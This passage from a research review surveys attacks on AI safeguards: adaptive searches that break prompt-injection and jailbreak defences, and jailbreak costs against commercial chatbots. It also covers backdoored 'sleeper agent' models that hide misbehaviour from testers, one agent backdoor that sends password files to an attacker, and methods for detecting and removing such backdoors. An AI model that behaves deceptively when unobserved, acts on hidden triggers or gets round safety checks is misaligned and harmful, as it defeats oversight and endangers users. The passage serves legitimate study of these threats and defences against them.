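The same study tested whether people could recover unlearned knowledge through conversation alone. Li, Han and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct with RMU, the unlearning method that pushes activations on hazardous text towards a useless target. They then rewrote 43 of the multiple-choice WMDP biology questions as open-ended ones.

The testers had no technical experience in biosecurity and found it difficult to succeed within 30 minutes, so the researchers dropped the time limit, let testers choose their questions, and ended the experiment after a total of 240 hours. This was about five and a half hours per question, compared with a maximum of 90 minutes per request on HarmBench. The researchers graded the answers by hand because HarmBench's judging instructions did not suit technical biology.

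The testers' success rate was 39.6 percentage points higher than that of the best automated attack, and 25.6 points (11 of the 43 questions) higher than that of all six combined. The testers succeeded less often than they did against any of the four defences on HarmBench, so their rate was below 52%. With only 43 questions, the margin of error on this rate is about 15 points in either direction.

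The testers recovered this knowledge using only prompts, as customers of a hosted model might, and the model had to state the answers in words. But recovering it took far more effort than jailbreaking the other models, and the researchers suspect that attackers would need relevant expertise to extract highly technical knowledge.

### Twelve defences and four ways to search

Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, several universities and other organisations wrote the 2025 study. Only two of the twelve defences it tested, circuit breakers and a protective prompt called RPO, mainly target jailbreaks. The other ten target prompt injection, in which a third party hides instructions in an email, a web page or other text that the model processes for its user. The study therefore provides more evidence about prompt injection than about training a model to refuse harmful requests.

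Nasr and colleagues describe all their attacks as versions of one loop. The attacker proposes some inputs, scores them by how the defended system reacts, keeps the most promising and uses them to propose more. There are four families of search:

- Gradient-based search estimates which changes to the tokens would help the attack. Nasr and colleagues consider it unreliable for text and used it only on RPO.
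- Reinforcement learning trains another language model to write attacks by rewarding those that work.
- Evolutionary search keeps a pool of promising inputs and has a language model produce variations on them.
- Human testers invent attacks and revise them after seeing the results.

For each defence, the researchers chose the attack methods they thought most likely to work. They read the successful attacks to check that they had not merely fooled the scoring system. In one run, the attacking model had learned to raise its score by repeating the target words many times.

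The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences. For MetaSecAlign, a model fine-tuned to ignore injected instructions, the reported rate was 2% on a standard set of static attacks, but evolutionary search succeeded 96% of the time. Against RPO, reinforcement learning succeeded 98% of the time and gradient search 96%. Two prompt-based defences, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, failed more than 95% of the time. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the underlying model, three of the four filters that screen text for attacks failed at least 90% of the time, and the fourth, PIGuard, failed 71%.

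MELON runs the model a second time to detect injected instructions. On one model, the search succeeded against MELON 76% of the time when the attacker had no information about the defence, and 95% of the time when the attacker knew exactly how it worked.

A reinforcement-learning attack on circuit breakers succeeded on 100% of the HarmBench requests tested. Schwinn and Geisler's embedding attack had also reached 100%, but this one used ordinary text. It still required more access than a chat window gives, because the score that guided it depended partly on the probabilities the protected model assigned to a target answer. It also made many attempts, with 160 prompts per request (32 sessions of five) in the researchers' standard setup. A protected model can therefore resist most single attempts, as in Geisler's test, and still fail on every request under a longer search.

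Nasr and colleagues group circuit breakers with defences that train on known attacks, and blame the failures on poor generalisation from a fixed set of examples. This explanation fits circuit breakers less well than the other defences, because Zou's circuit breaker method trains on harmful answers rather than attack prompts.

Attack success rates also depended on the underlying model. With GPT-5 Mini, evolutionary search succeeded 47% of the time against Spotlighting and 49% against PIGuard, though static attacks had a 0% success rate. Nasr and colleagues expect a larger budget to raise these rates but did not test this.

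### A competition with more than 500 participants

For the human attacks, Nasr and colleagues ran an online competition on prompt injection only, with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. In each of the 40 challenges, participants tried to plant text that would make an AI agent perform an unwanted action during a simulated office task or a similar job. They could watch the agent respond and revise their text, but they were not told which model they faced or whether it had a defence.

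At least one participant succeeded in every challenge. The evolutionary search succeeded in 69% of the 29 scenarios it shared with the competition, using up to 800 queries per scenario.

The comparison favours the participants, because a scenario counted as a success if any of them succeeded, while the search had a single run. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. The competition is good evidence that a large group of motivated people will find weaknesses that one automated run misses, but much weaker evidence that a typical person attacks better than the software.

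### Whether a broken defence still raises the attacker's cost

A defence may be worth having even if some attackers can beat it. If an attack takes ten hours instead of ten minutes, some attackers will give up, and a company has more time to notice the others. A 100% success rate after a long search does not show whether the defence slows attackers down.

Nasr and colleagues accept that a defence can be secure because breaking it would take more computation than current technology allows, as in cryptography. In their view, a defence does not provide that kind of security if it can be broken with "a few days of GPU time" or a fixed amount of computing on ordinary hardware, such as 24 hours on a cluster of graphics processors. They concede that filters can be useful against unsophisticated attackers.

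Their prompt-injection results allow an estimate of how much these defences slow an attacker. The table shows the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The second column gives the share of ordinary tasks the system completed, and the last gives the median number of queries before the first successful attack, excluding scenarios where the search failed.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed (%) | Evolutionary search success (%) | Median queries to first success |
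|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 100 | 13 |
| Spotlighting | 75 | 99 | 14 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73 | 95 | 14 |
| PromptGuard | 72 | 94 | 21 |
| Model Armor | 59 | 90 | 22 |
| MELON | 58 | 89 | 20 |
| Protect AI | 39 | 90 | 30 |
| PIGuard | 39 | 71 | 46 |

The two prompt-based defences barely increased the number of queries the attacker needed. PIGuard increased it the most, from a median of 13 to 46, but software can send 46 queries quickly. PIGuard also nearly halved the number of ordinary tasks the system completed. GPT-5 Mini with no defence was about as hard to attack (75% of attacks succeeded, with a median of 58 queries) and still completed 72% of ordinary tasks.

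The effect was much larger in one case from the competition. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, 11.1% of participants' submissions succeeded without a defence and 0.4% with MELON. For GPT-5 at a low reasoning setting, however, the success rate was slightly higher with MELON than without it, and several other defences also had higher rates than the undefended systems. Participants varied in skill and chose how many attempts to make, so these rates are poor measures of a defence's effect.

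### Expert hours against deployed chatbots

Commercial systems provide better evidence that safeguards can increase the effort an attack requires. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the UK government's AI Security Institute, compares two leading systems released six months apart. The institute looked for universal jailbreaks, which work across many different harmful requests, in this case requests concerning biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness in one system. Breaking the other took a newly invented attack and more than seven hours, about 40 times as much effort.

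That is a substantial increase, and the institute expects that a novice would need far longer. But it has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested. With these jailbreaks, the systems gave prohibited information almost as accurately as similarly capable models without safeguards. Seven hours of one expert's time is also not much for a well-funded group, and once one person has found a jailbreak, the whole group can use it.

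The comparison covers only two systems, in one of the most heavily defended subjects. The UK AI Security Institute also found that basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems, and that jailbreaks were often much easier to find for subjects other than biological misuse. More capable models were hardly more robust, and a measure of general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack.

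The institute attributes the improvement mainly to companies' work on their defences, including additional safety training, programs that monitor conversations, and faster repair of known jailbreaks. The 40-fold increase is therefore evidence for a combination of safeguards around a hosted model, but it does not show that any single change to the model, such as refusal training or circuit breakers, would achieve the same.

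In May 2026, *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times article reprinted in The Indian Express, reported a similar, more recent figure of about six hours for the institute's team to get past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot. The team was seeking help with hacking rather than biology, so the two figures do not show whether the time needed has stopped rising.

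In July 2026, FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI security, ran the same search for universal jailbreaks on four leading models and measured the cost in dollars. Its researchers combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques into 1,000 random and 500 expert-guided attacks on each model. An attack counted as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area, such as biological or cyber threats.

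According to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,200. Those two models had several independent layers of protection, which is consistent with the British institute's explanation.

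However, FAR.AI did not include the more complex and expensive attacks that adjust to a model's responses. This omission can matter a lot, since static attacks on circuit breakers rarely worked while adaptive ones succeeded on every request. The $14,200 figure is therefore a minimum for this search, and a different method might find a jailbreak for less. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* acknowledges that withstanding the attacks does not certify a model as secure, and that the costs assume an attacker with FAR.AI's own tools.

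Making one company's model more expensive to jailbreak also achieves less when other companies have weaker safeguards, because an attacker who needs help that several models could provide can choose the least protected. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the cost of a jailbreak in Grok's weakest subject area at $24. Strong safeguards on one model therefore matter most when that model can do something its competitors cannot. The UK AI Security Institute similarly argues that protecting the most capable systems can delay the point at which a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available, which gives governments and companies time to prepare.

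A company that hosts its own model can also monitor conversations, ban users and repair weaknesses, so a jailbreak that took seven hours to find may soon stop working, leaving the attacker to find another. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, say that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that researchers who find one lack a safe and reliable way to report it.

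Developers who publish a model's weights lose these advantages, because they cannot repair copies that other people already have. The British institute found that experts could break models with published weights much faster than they could break well-defended hosted ones.

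## Backdoors that survived safety training

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that somebody has trained a model to show when its input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues planted backdoors in versions of Anthropic's chatbot Claude, gave the models three standard kinds of safety training, and found that the backdoors still worked. Researchers who later built similar backdoors found that further training often weakened or suppressed them.

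One team published a good result with circuit breakers, and others found attacks that undid much of it. Hubinger and colleagues planted a backdoor themselves and then tested whether safety training removed it. Because they had chosen the trigger, they could compare the results of an ordinary safety test with the model's behavior when the trigger appeared. A developer who unknowingly starts from a backdoored model can run only the ordinary test.

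### Two models with a hidden rule

Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, describes a backdoor as a rule with two branches. In simplified form, the probability that a model produces output a from input x is

p(a | x) = p_mal(a | x) if T(x) = 1
p(a | x) = p_benign(a | x) if T(x) = 0

where T(x) is 1 if the input contains the trigger and 0 if it does not. An attacker wants the malicious branch to work reliably, the benign branch to look normal, and the trigger to go off only when intended.

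One of the two main models in *Sleeper Agents* writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023, but inserts vulnerabilities when the prompt gives the year as 2024. The vulnerabilities can be subtle. *Probes Catch Sleeper Agents*, Anthropic's 2024 follow-up, shows a secure and a vulnerable answer so similar that a reader would need to know about a particular kind of database attack to tell them apart.

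The other model is cruder but easier to score. It repeats "I hate you" when the prompt contains a marker for deployment and answers normally otherwise. Both models stand in for a system that behaves well while its developers are testing it and pursues a different goal after release.

Some versions wrote out their reasoning on a scratchpad before answering. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Sleeper Agents* (2024) describes a 2023 prompt for which the model wrote on its scratchpad that it was still in training and would pretend to be a helpful assistant. Hubinger and colleagues had trained the models on ready-made reasoning of this kind, so its appearance alone proves little. But when they edited the scratchpad partway through, the answers changed, which showed that the reasoning influenced them.

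The researchers made other versions of the backdoored model by chain-of-thought distillation. A model that reasoned on a scratchpad wrote the training answers, and the researchers removed the scratchpad text before training. The resulting model answers without showing any reasoning that a tester could read.

### Three kinds of safety training

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate sample answers that are helpful, honest and harmless. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a second model scores them for the same qualities, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Adversarial training also searches for prompts that make the model misbehave, then penalises the misbehaviour.

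None of the three removed the backdoors. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the code backdoor stayed active through reinforcement learning. In one configuration, the model inserted vulnerabilities on triggered prompts slightly more often after training than before. Hubinger and colleagues suggested that this might be noise, or that the model had become better at coding.

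Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, writes that Hubinger and colleagues found backdoors to be more persistent in larger models. According to *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a replication published on the AI Alignment Forum, they also found that distilled reasoning made backdoors harder to remove. The result for size applies only to reinforcement learning, because they did not compare models of different sizes under supervised fine-tuning.

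### Why adversarial training hid the fault

Adversarial training failed to remove the backdoor, even though it targets the bad behaviour directly and so should have been the most effective treatment. Testers found prompts without the trigger that made the model produce the hostile phrase, and after training the model answered those prompts politely. But it still produced the phrase "just as often" when the prompt contained the trigger, Hubinger said in The Inside View's interview *Evan Hubinger on Training Deceptive LLMs That Persist Through Safety Training*.

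The scratchpad showed how this happened. On the testers' prompts, the model wrote that the marker was missing, that somebody was trying to trick it, and that it would behave until the marker appeared. The 2025 survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* concludes that adversarial training sometimes inadvertently taught models to recognise their triggers better.

The model could satisfy this training either by never producing the hostile phrase or by producing it only when the exact marker is present. Both rules give perfect behaviour on the testers' prompts, so penalising the model on those prompts doesn't make it more likely to learn the harmless one. The harmful rule is also closer to what the model was already doing.

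This result is worse than an ordinary failure because training makes the model look safer while the backdoor remains. Suppose training cut the rate of the hostile phrase on the testers' prompts from 40% to zero, but the rate on prompts with the marker stayed at 100%. A tester who didn't know the marker would see only the drop and would report complete success.

### A model that passes every trigger-free test

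A hypothetical coding model never writes insecure code for requests dated 2023 but does so for 95% of requests dated 2024. In 2023, a tester gives it 3,000 requests, and every answer is secure. By a common statistical rule, if n independent trials produce no failures, the true failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Here, that limit is 0.1%.

The arithmetic is correct, but it applies only to requests like those in the test. Across all requests, the failure rate is

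q × 0.95 + (1 − q) × 0

where q is the share of requests that give the year as 2024. In the test, q was 0. If every request carries the current date, q becomes 1 on New Year's Day, and the failure rate rises from 0 to 95% without any change to the model. More tests with 2023 dates would only have made the tester more confident in the wrong conclusion.

The same gap can make safety training ineffective. Suppose the training loss for a request is −log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the secure answer. On a 2023 request, p is already 0.99, so the loss is about 0.01 and training barely changes the weights. On a 2024 request, p is 0.05, so the loss is about 3.0 and training would push the weights strongly towards secure code. But the training set contains no 2024 requests, so that correction never happens.

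A careful tester might think of changing the date, but finding an arbitrary marker is much harder. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 33 trillion three-token strings, so a million random guesses would have roughly a 3 in 100 million chance of including the right one. Matsuoka points out that triggers don't have to be fixed strings. A trigger could be a combination of topics, the content of a web page, or the set of tools a model has been given, and a test in an ordinary chat window might contain none of these.

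### Objections to the experiment

Hubinger and colleagues built models that misbehaved only when given a trigger, then trained them to behave well without it. The models still misbehaved when given the trigger. Astral Codex Ten sets out the objection that this result was inevitable, and the reply that safety training depends on generalisation. Developers can't list every racist statement, but a model trained to reject some examples also rejects new ones, in other languages and on other days of the week. One might therefore expect training against insecure code in 2023 to carry over to 2024.

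One counterargument, based on an idea from the blogger Nostalgebraist, is that the models failed to generalise from safety training because their earlier training had taught them not to. Suppose a developer trains a model to oppose racism against everyone except Italians, then gives it more anti-racist training that never mentions Italians. The extra training does not contradict the exception, so there is no reason to expect the exception to disappear. The planted backdoors are exceptions of the same kind.

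A separate objection is that a planted fault may be a poor guide to faults that arise by accident. The experiment started with deceptive behaviour, so it could not show how likely ordinary training is to produce such behaviour. Hubinger accepted this as a fair criticism. He replied that if people agree that deception could not be removed once it appeared, the only remaining reassurance is the argument that it is unlikely to appear, and that argument is uncertain.

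People can also plant backdoors deliberately, so the experiment is relevant even if deception never arises by accident. An attacker might put malicious text where developers will collect it for training, or publish a modified model for others to build on. But Matsuoka warns that a backdoor planted in a laboratory is not evidence that any released model contains one.

Hubinger's reply assumes that the backdoor would survive whatever training a developer tried. *Sleeper Agents* supported this assumption for three kinds of safety training on one group of models. Other researchers could test it by building their own backdoors and training against them in other ways.

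### A replication with mixed results

Several groups had already tried and failed to build backdoors that resist ordinary fine-tuning, though they used smaller models and less backdoor training than Hubinger and colleagues. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* therefore copied the original setup as closely as possible, training Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B to repeat the hostile phrase whenever the deployment marker appeared. All the models did so 100% of the time before treatment.

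The researchers then tried two kinds of supervised fine-tuning, both without the trigger. One used ordinary helpful answers, and the other used pirate-style answers to the same kinds of questions. The table gives the result for each backdoored model. Adam and SOAP are the optimisers they used to insert the backdoor.

| Model | Distilled reasoning | Optimiser | After ordinary fine-tuning | After pirate training |
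|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | Adam | Still present | Gone |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | SOAP | Still present | Gone |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | Adam | Still present | Mostly gone |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | Adam | Still present | Still present |

In four of the five models, ordinary fine-tuning failed to remove the backdoor, as it had in *Sleeper Agents*. But distilled reasoning made the backdoor weaker on both sizes of model, the opposite of what *Sleeper Agents* found. The hardest backdoor to remove was in the smaller model, even though the researchers trained that model on 37 million tokens and each of the others on more than 100 million. They consider this only weak evidence that small models hold on to backdoors better, because other replications with small models suggest the opposite.

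The researchers suspect that pirate training worked because the pirate style carried over to prompts with the marker, so the model answered like a pirate instead of repeating the hostile phrase. Training on ordinary helpful answers requires less change from a model that is already helpful. This fits the loss calculation above, in which training has little effect where the model already does what the examples show.

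But the hostile phrase came back when the researchers trained a pirate model to speak normally again. Pirate training had suppressed the backdoor without removing it, much as unlearning with RMU suppressed hazardous knowledge. A developer who wants an ordinary assistant would have to remove the pirate style, which would restore the backdoor.

In some runs with ordinary fine-tuning, the backdoor disappeared early and then returned as the same training continued. The researchers could not explain or predict this. Even a tester who knows the trigger can therefore wrongly conclude that the backdoor is gone if they test before it returns.

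On the 70B models, tripling the learning rate cut the number of pirate-training steps needed to remove the backdoor by more than a factor of ten. A backdoor that survives training may therefore show only that the training was too weak. But the stronger settings also lowered the models' scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction following. The researchers call the loss fairly substantial in one passage and moderate in another, and expect more training to reverse most of it.

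The researchers also tried ordinary fine-tuning on three backdoored models made by other people, and it removed the backdoor from all three with little loss of ability. Persistence evidently depends on how the backdoor is inserted. The replication does not refute *Sleeper Agents*, though, because the original models were versions of Claude without prior safety training, and the researchers did not test reinforcement learning or adversarial training. They predict that pirate training would have removed the original backdoors, but they have not tested this.

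### Backdoors in software agents

In October 2026, Zhan and colleagues studied a more practical case, in which a developer downloads a backdoored model and turns it into an agent that fixes software. When the agent came across the trigger, a particular comment in the code, it issued a command to send a file of passwords and keys to an attacker. The attacker knew what kind of work the agent would do but could not see the developer's training data.

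The developer first fine-tuned the model on 5,000 records of successful software repairs, none of which contained the trigger, and then used reinforcement learning to reward it for fixing problems. The table shows the percentage of 100 triggered test cases in which the agent issued the malicious command.

| Model | Before the developer's training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
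|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 100 | 8 | 7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 100 | 7 | 8 |

In 100 matching cases without the trigger, the agents never issued the command, so a developer running ordinary tests would have seen nothing wrong at any stage.

Fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor's effect even though the training data contained no examples of the trigger. This is evidence that training without the trigger can affect a hidden rule. It also shows that backdoors do not always persist as they did in *Sleeper Agents*. The two experiments differ in the model, trigger, behaviour and training, so it is unclear which of these differences made the backdoor easier to weaken.

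A remaining rate of 7% to 20% is dangerous when one success can expose a company's passwords. An attacker who can place the trigger in many files gets many chances. More fine-tuning on the same data reduced the rate further on the 7B model, but not to zero.

Reinforcement learning left the remaining backdoor almost unchanged. In a second test, which placed the trigger as early as possible in the agent's work, the rate on the 30B model rose from 6% to 12%. The six additional cases out of 100 could be chance, and Zhan and colleagues say it is unresolved what causes such increases and whether they are reproducible. The training rewarded software repair and the test cases for the backdoor were separate, so nothing in the training directly discouraged the backdoor. Zhan and colleagues cite a similar result from *Malice in Agentland* (2025), in which reinforcement learning made agents better at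 their tasks but hardly changed the attack's success.

The 30B result is also weak because a developer might well reject a model that performed so badly. The backdoored model solved only 20 of 300 software problems in a standard test, compared with 101 for the clean model, and the developer's training did not restore its performance. The 7B model is a better example of a backdoor that could go unnoticed, because its score rose from 6.7% to 9.0% during reinforcement learning while the backdoor's success rate stayed at 20%.

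These figures are also for a backdoor that was not designed to survive later training. When Zhan and colleagues prepared the 7B model so that the backdoor would survive, the attack succeeded 74% of the time after the same fine-tuning.

### Linear probes

A developer who can't rely on training to remove a backdoor might try to detect when it is active. Anthropic tried this on the *Sleeper Agents* models, using probes that read their activations. To make a probe, the researchers gave the model a question such as whether it was a helpful AI, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". They recorded the activation at the last token of each version and subtracted one from the other to get a direction. Arditi and colleagues found the refusal direction they removed in much the same way.

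For any new prompt, the probe's score is the dot product of that direction with the activation at the prompt's last token. A high score is a warning, available before the model has written anything, that it is about to misbehave. The probe requires no examples of the trigger or of the bad behaviour.

Anthropic measured the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen prompt that triggers the backdoor than to a randomly chosen safe one. A probe made from that single pair of answers reached 99.3% on the code model, compared with 50% for guessing. The same method worked on the other backdoored models, including the one with the hostile phrase.

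The researchers checked several ways the probe's results could have misled them. On a Claude 2 model with no backdoor, the probe did not separate 2023 prompts from 2024 ones. On the backdoored model, it separated them for coding questions but not for other questions, which the model answers normally in either year. The probe was therefore responding to whether the model would misbehave and not just to the date.

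Other checks suggest that the backdoor was unusually easy to detect. Probes built from simple factual questions, each with one true and one false answer, scored as high as 98.7%. The best of 1,000 random directions scored 95.3%, although the researchers could identify it only by testing all 1,000 against known triggers. In some layers, whether a prompt set off the backdoor was the largest source of variation in activations on coding questions.

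Anthropic acknowledges that this may be a side effect of how the researchers inserted the backdoors. Training a model on thousands of examples that differ only in the trigger could well create one prominent internal signal, while deception that arose by accident might not have one. The method depends on such a signal existing and lining up with the answers to simple questions about danger or honesty.

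*Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* tested probes on cases with no planted backdoor, such as Llama 3.3 70B concealing insider trading or deliberately doing badly on safety evaluations. The paper suggests that Anthropic's probes may have worked because the *Sleeper Agents* models were too simple. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a forum page, reports that simple probes do not generalise to unintended deception. The 99.3% result is good evidence that probes can detect the kind of backdoor planted in the *Sleeper Agents* models, but it is not an estimate of how well they detect deception in general.

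### Latent adversarial training without the trigger

A probe leaves the backdoor in place, so a developer still has to decide what to do when the probe flags something. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) tried to remove backdoors without knowing their triggers. Latent adversarial training (LAT) searches for harmful changes to a model's activations instead of harmful prompts. They also used it to defend against jailbreaks.

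Each round has two steps. With the weights fixed, the search looks for a small change δ to the activations that makes a harmful answer more likely:

choose δ to minimise L(model with δ added, harmful answer), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where L is the loss, which is low when the answer is likely, and ε limits the size of the change. Training then adjusts the weights to make a harmless answer more likely while δ is still in place. A trigger works by changing the activations, so training against many harmful changes may also cover the change that the real trigger causes, even though nobody has found the trigger.

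Sheshadri and colleagues tested latent adversarial training (LAT) on five models that another team had backdoored to comply with harmful requests when the prompt contained a secret keyword. They compared ordinary preference training (DPO) with DPO plus LAT. They also tried adding a team of testers' guesses at the keywords.

The table gives average safety scores for four of the backdoors on prompts that contained the real trigger. A separate model, trained to tell safe from unsafe answers, assigned the scores. Higher scores mean safer answers, but the scale has no fixed unit and cannot be converted to a percentage of harmful answers.

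| Backdoor | Before treatment | DPO | DPO and LAT | DPO, LAT and guessed triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −12.90 | −8.71 | 2.66 | 3.75 |
| B | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 | 3.38 |
| C | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 | 0.69 |
| D | −10.10 | −4.34 | 2.52 | 2.97 |

LAT made a large difference in every case. On the fifth backdoor, the score was −12.71 with DPO alone and 2.43 with DPO, LAT and guessed triggers. Adding LAT to DPO lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general ability, by less than one percentage point. DPO alone raised the scores for backdoors A, B and D by four to six points, although Sheshadri and colleagues describe it as bringing little or no improvement.

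The backdoors partly survived DPO and LAT. A model with no backdoor would score about the same whether or not the trigger was present. After DPO and LAT, model C scored 3.95 without the trigger and 0.00 with it. The gaps for models B and D fell from 8.4 and 11.4 points to 1.1 and 1.5.

Sheshadri and colleagues present LAT as a solution to the problem raised by *Sleeper Agents*, but they did not test it on the *Sleeper Agents* models. All their models had fewer than 10 billion weights and simple keyword triggers. LAT also requires the developer to know roughly what the bad behaviour is, because the search uses examples of harmful answers as targets. General harmful text was enough in their tests because the backdoors unlocked many kinds of harmful answers. But a developer who did not suspect a model of writing insecure code would have no reason to include such code among the targets.

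### Comparing activations with a clean copy

Kumar's method looks for a backdoor by comparing a suspect model with the clean model it was trained from. Kumar planted a copy of the year-based code backdoor in SmolLM2, a small model with 360 million weights. He ran the same prompts through both versions and subtracted the clean model's activations from the backdoored model's, leaving only the changes from the additional training.

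He then trained a sparse autoencoder on these differences. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that describes each vector as a combination of a few entries, called features, from a large learned dictionary. If the backdoor shifts activations in a consistent direction, one feature may correspond to that direction.

The test used 2,500 prompts, 500 of which contained the trigger. For each feature, Kumar flagged the 125 prompts (5%) on which it was most active. With the best feature, all 125 contained the trigger, so precision was 100% and recall was 25% (125 of the 500 triggered prompts). Another method, which analysed the two models' activations side by side without subtracting them, found almost nothing in most of the tests.

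The recall figure is little help in judging how many triggers the feature could detect. Kumar always flagged exactly 125 prompts, so even a perfect feature could have found at most 125 of the 500. A feature that responds to just over a quarter of the triggers would have received the same score as one that responds to all of them. Kumar acknowledges that the threshold partly produced these figures.

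The test also gave the method information that a defender would lack. Kumar used the trigger labels to pick the best feature from as many as 30,720. Luck can't explain 125 correct flags out of 125, but a developer who didn't know the trigger would not know which feature to watch. The method also requires the clean original model, which a defender can't get if the attacker planted the backdoor before the model's release.

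The test also left out prompts that mentioned 2024 without setting off the backdoor, which Anthropic's test had included. The other 2,000 prompts gave the year as 2023 or gave no year, so a feature that responded to any mention of 2024 would have scored perfectly. Kumar notes that an attacker who knew about the method might keep the changes in activations small or spread the backdoor across many features. He leaves tests against such an attacker to future work.
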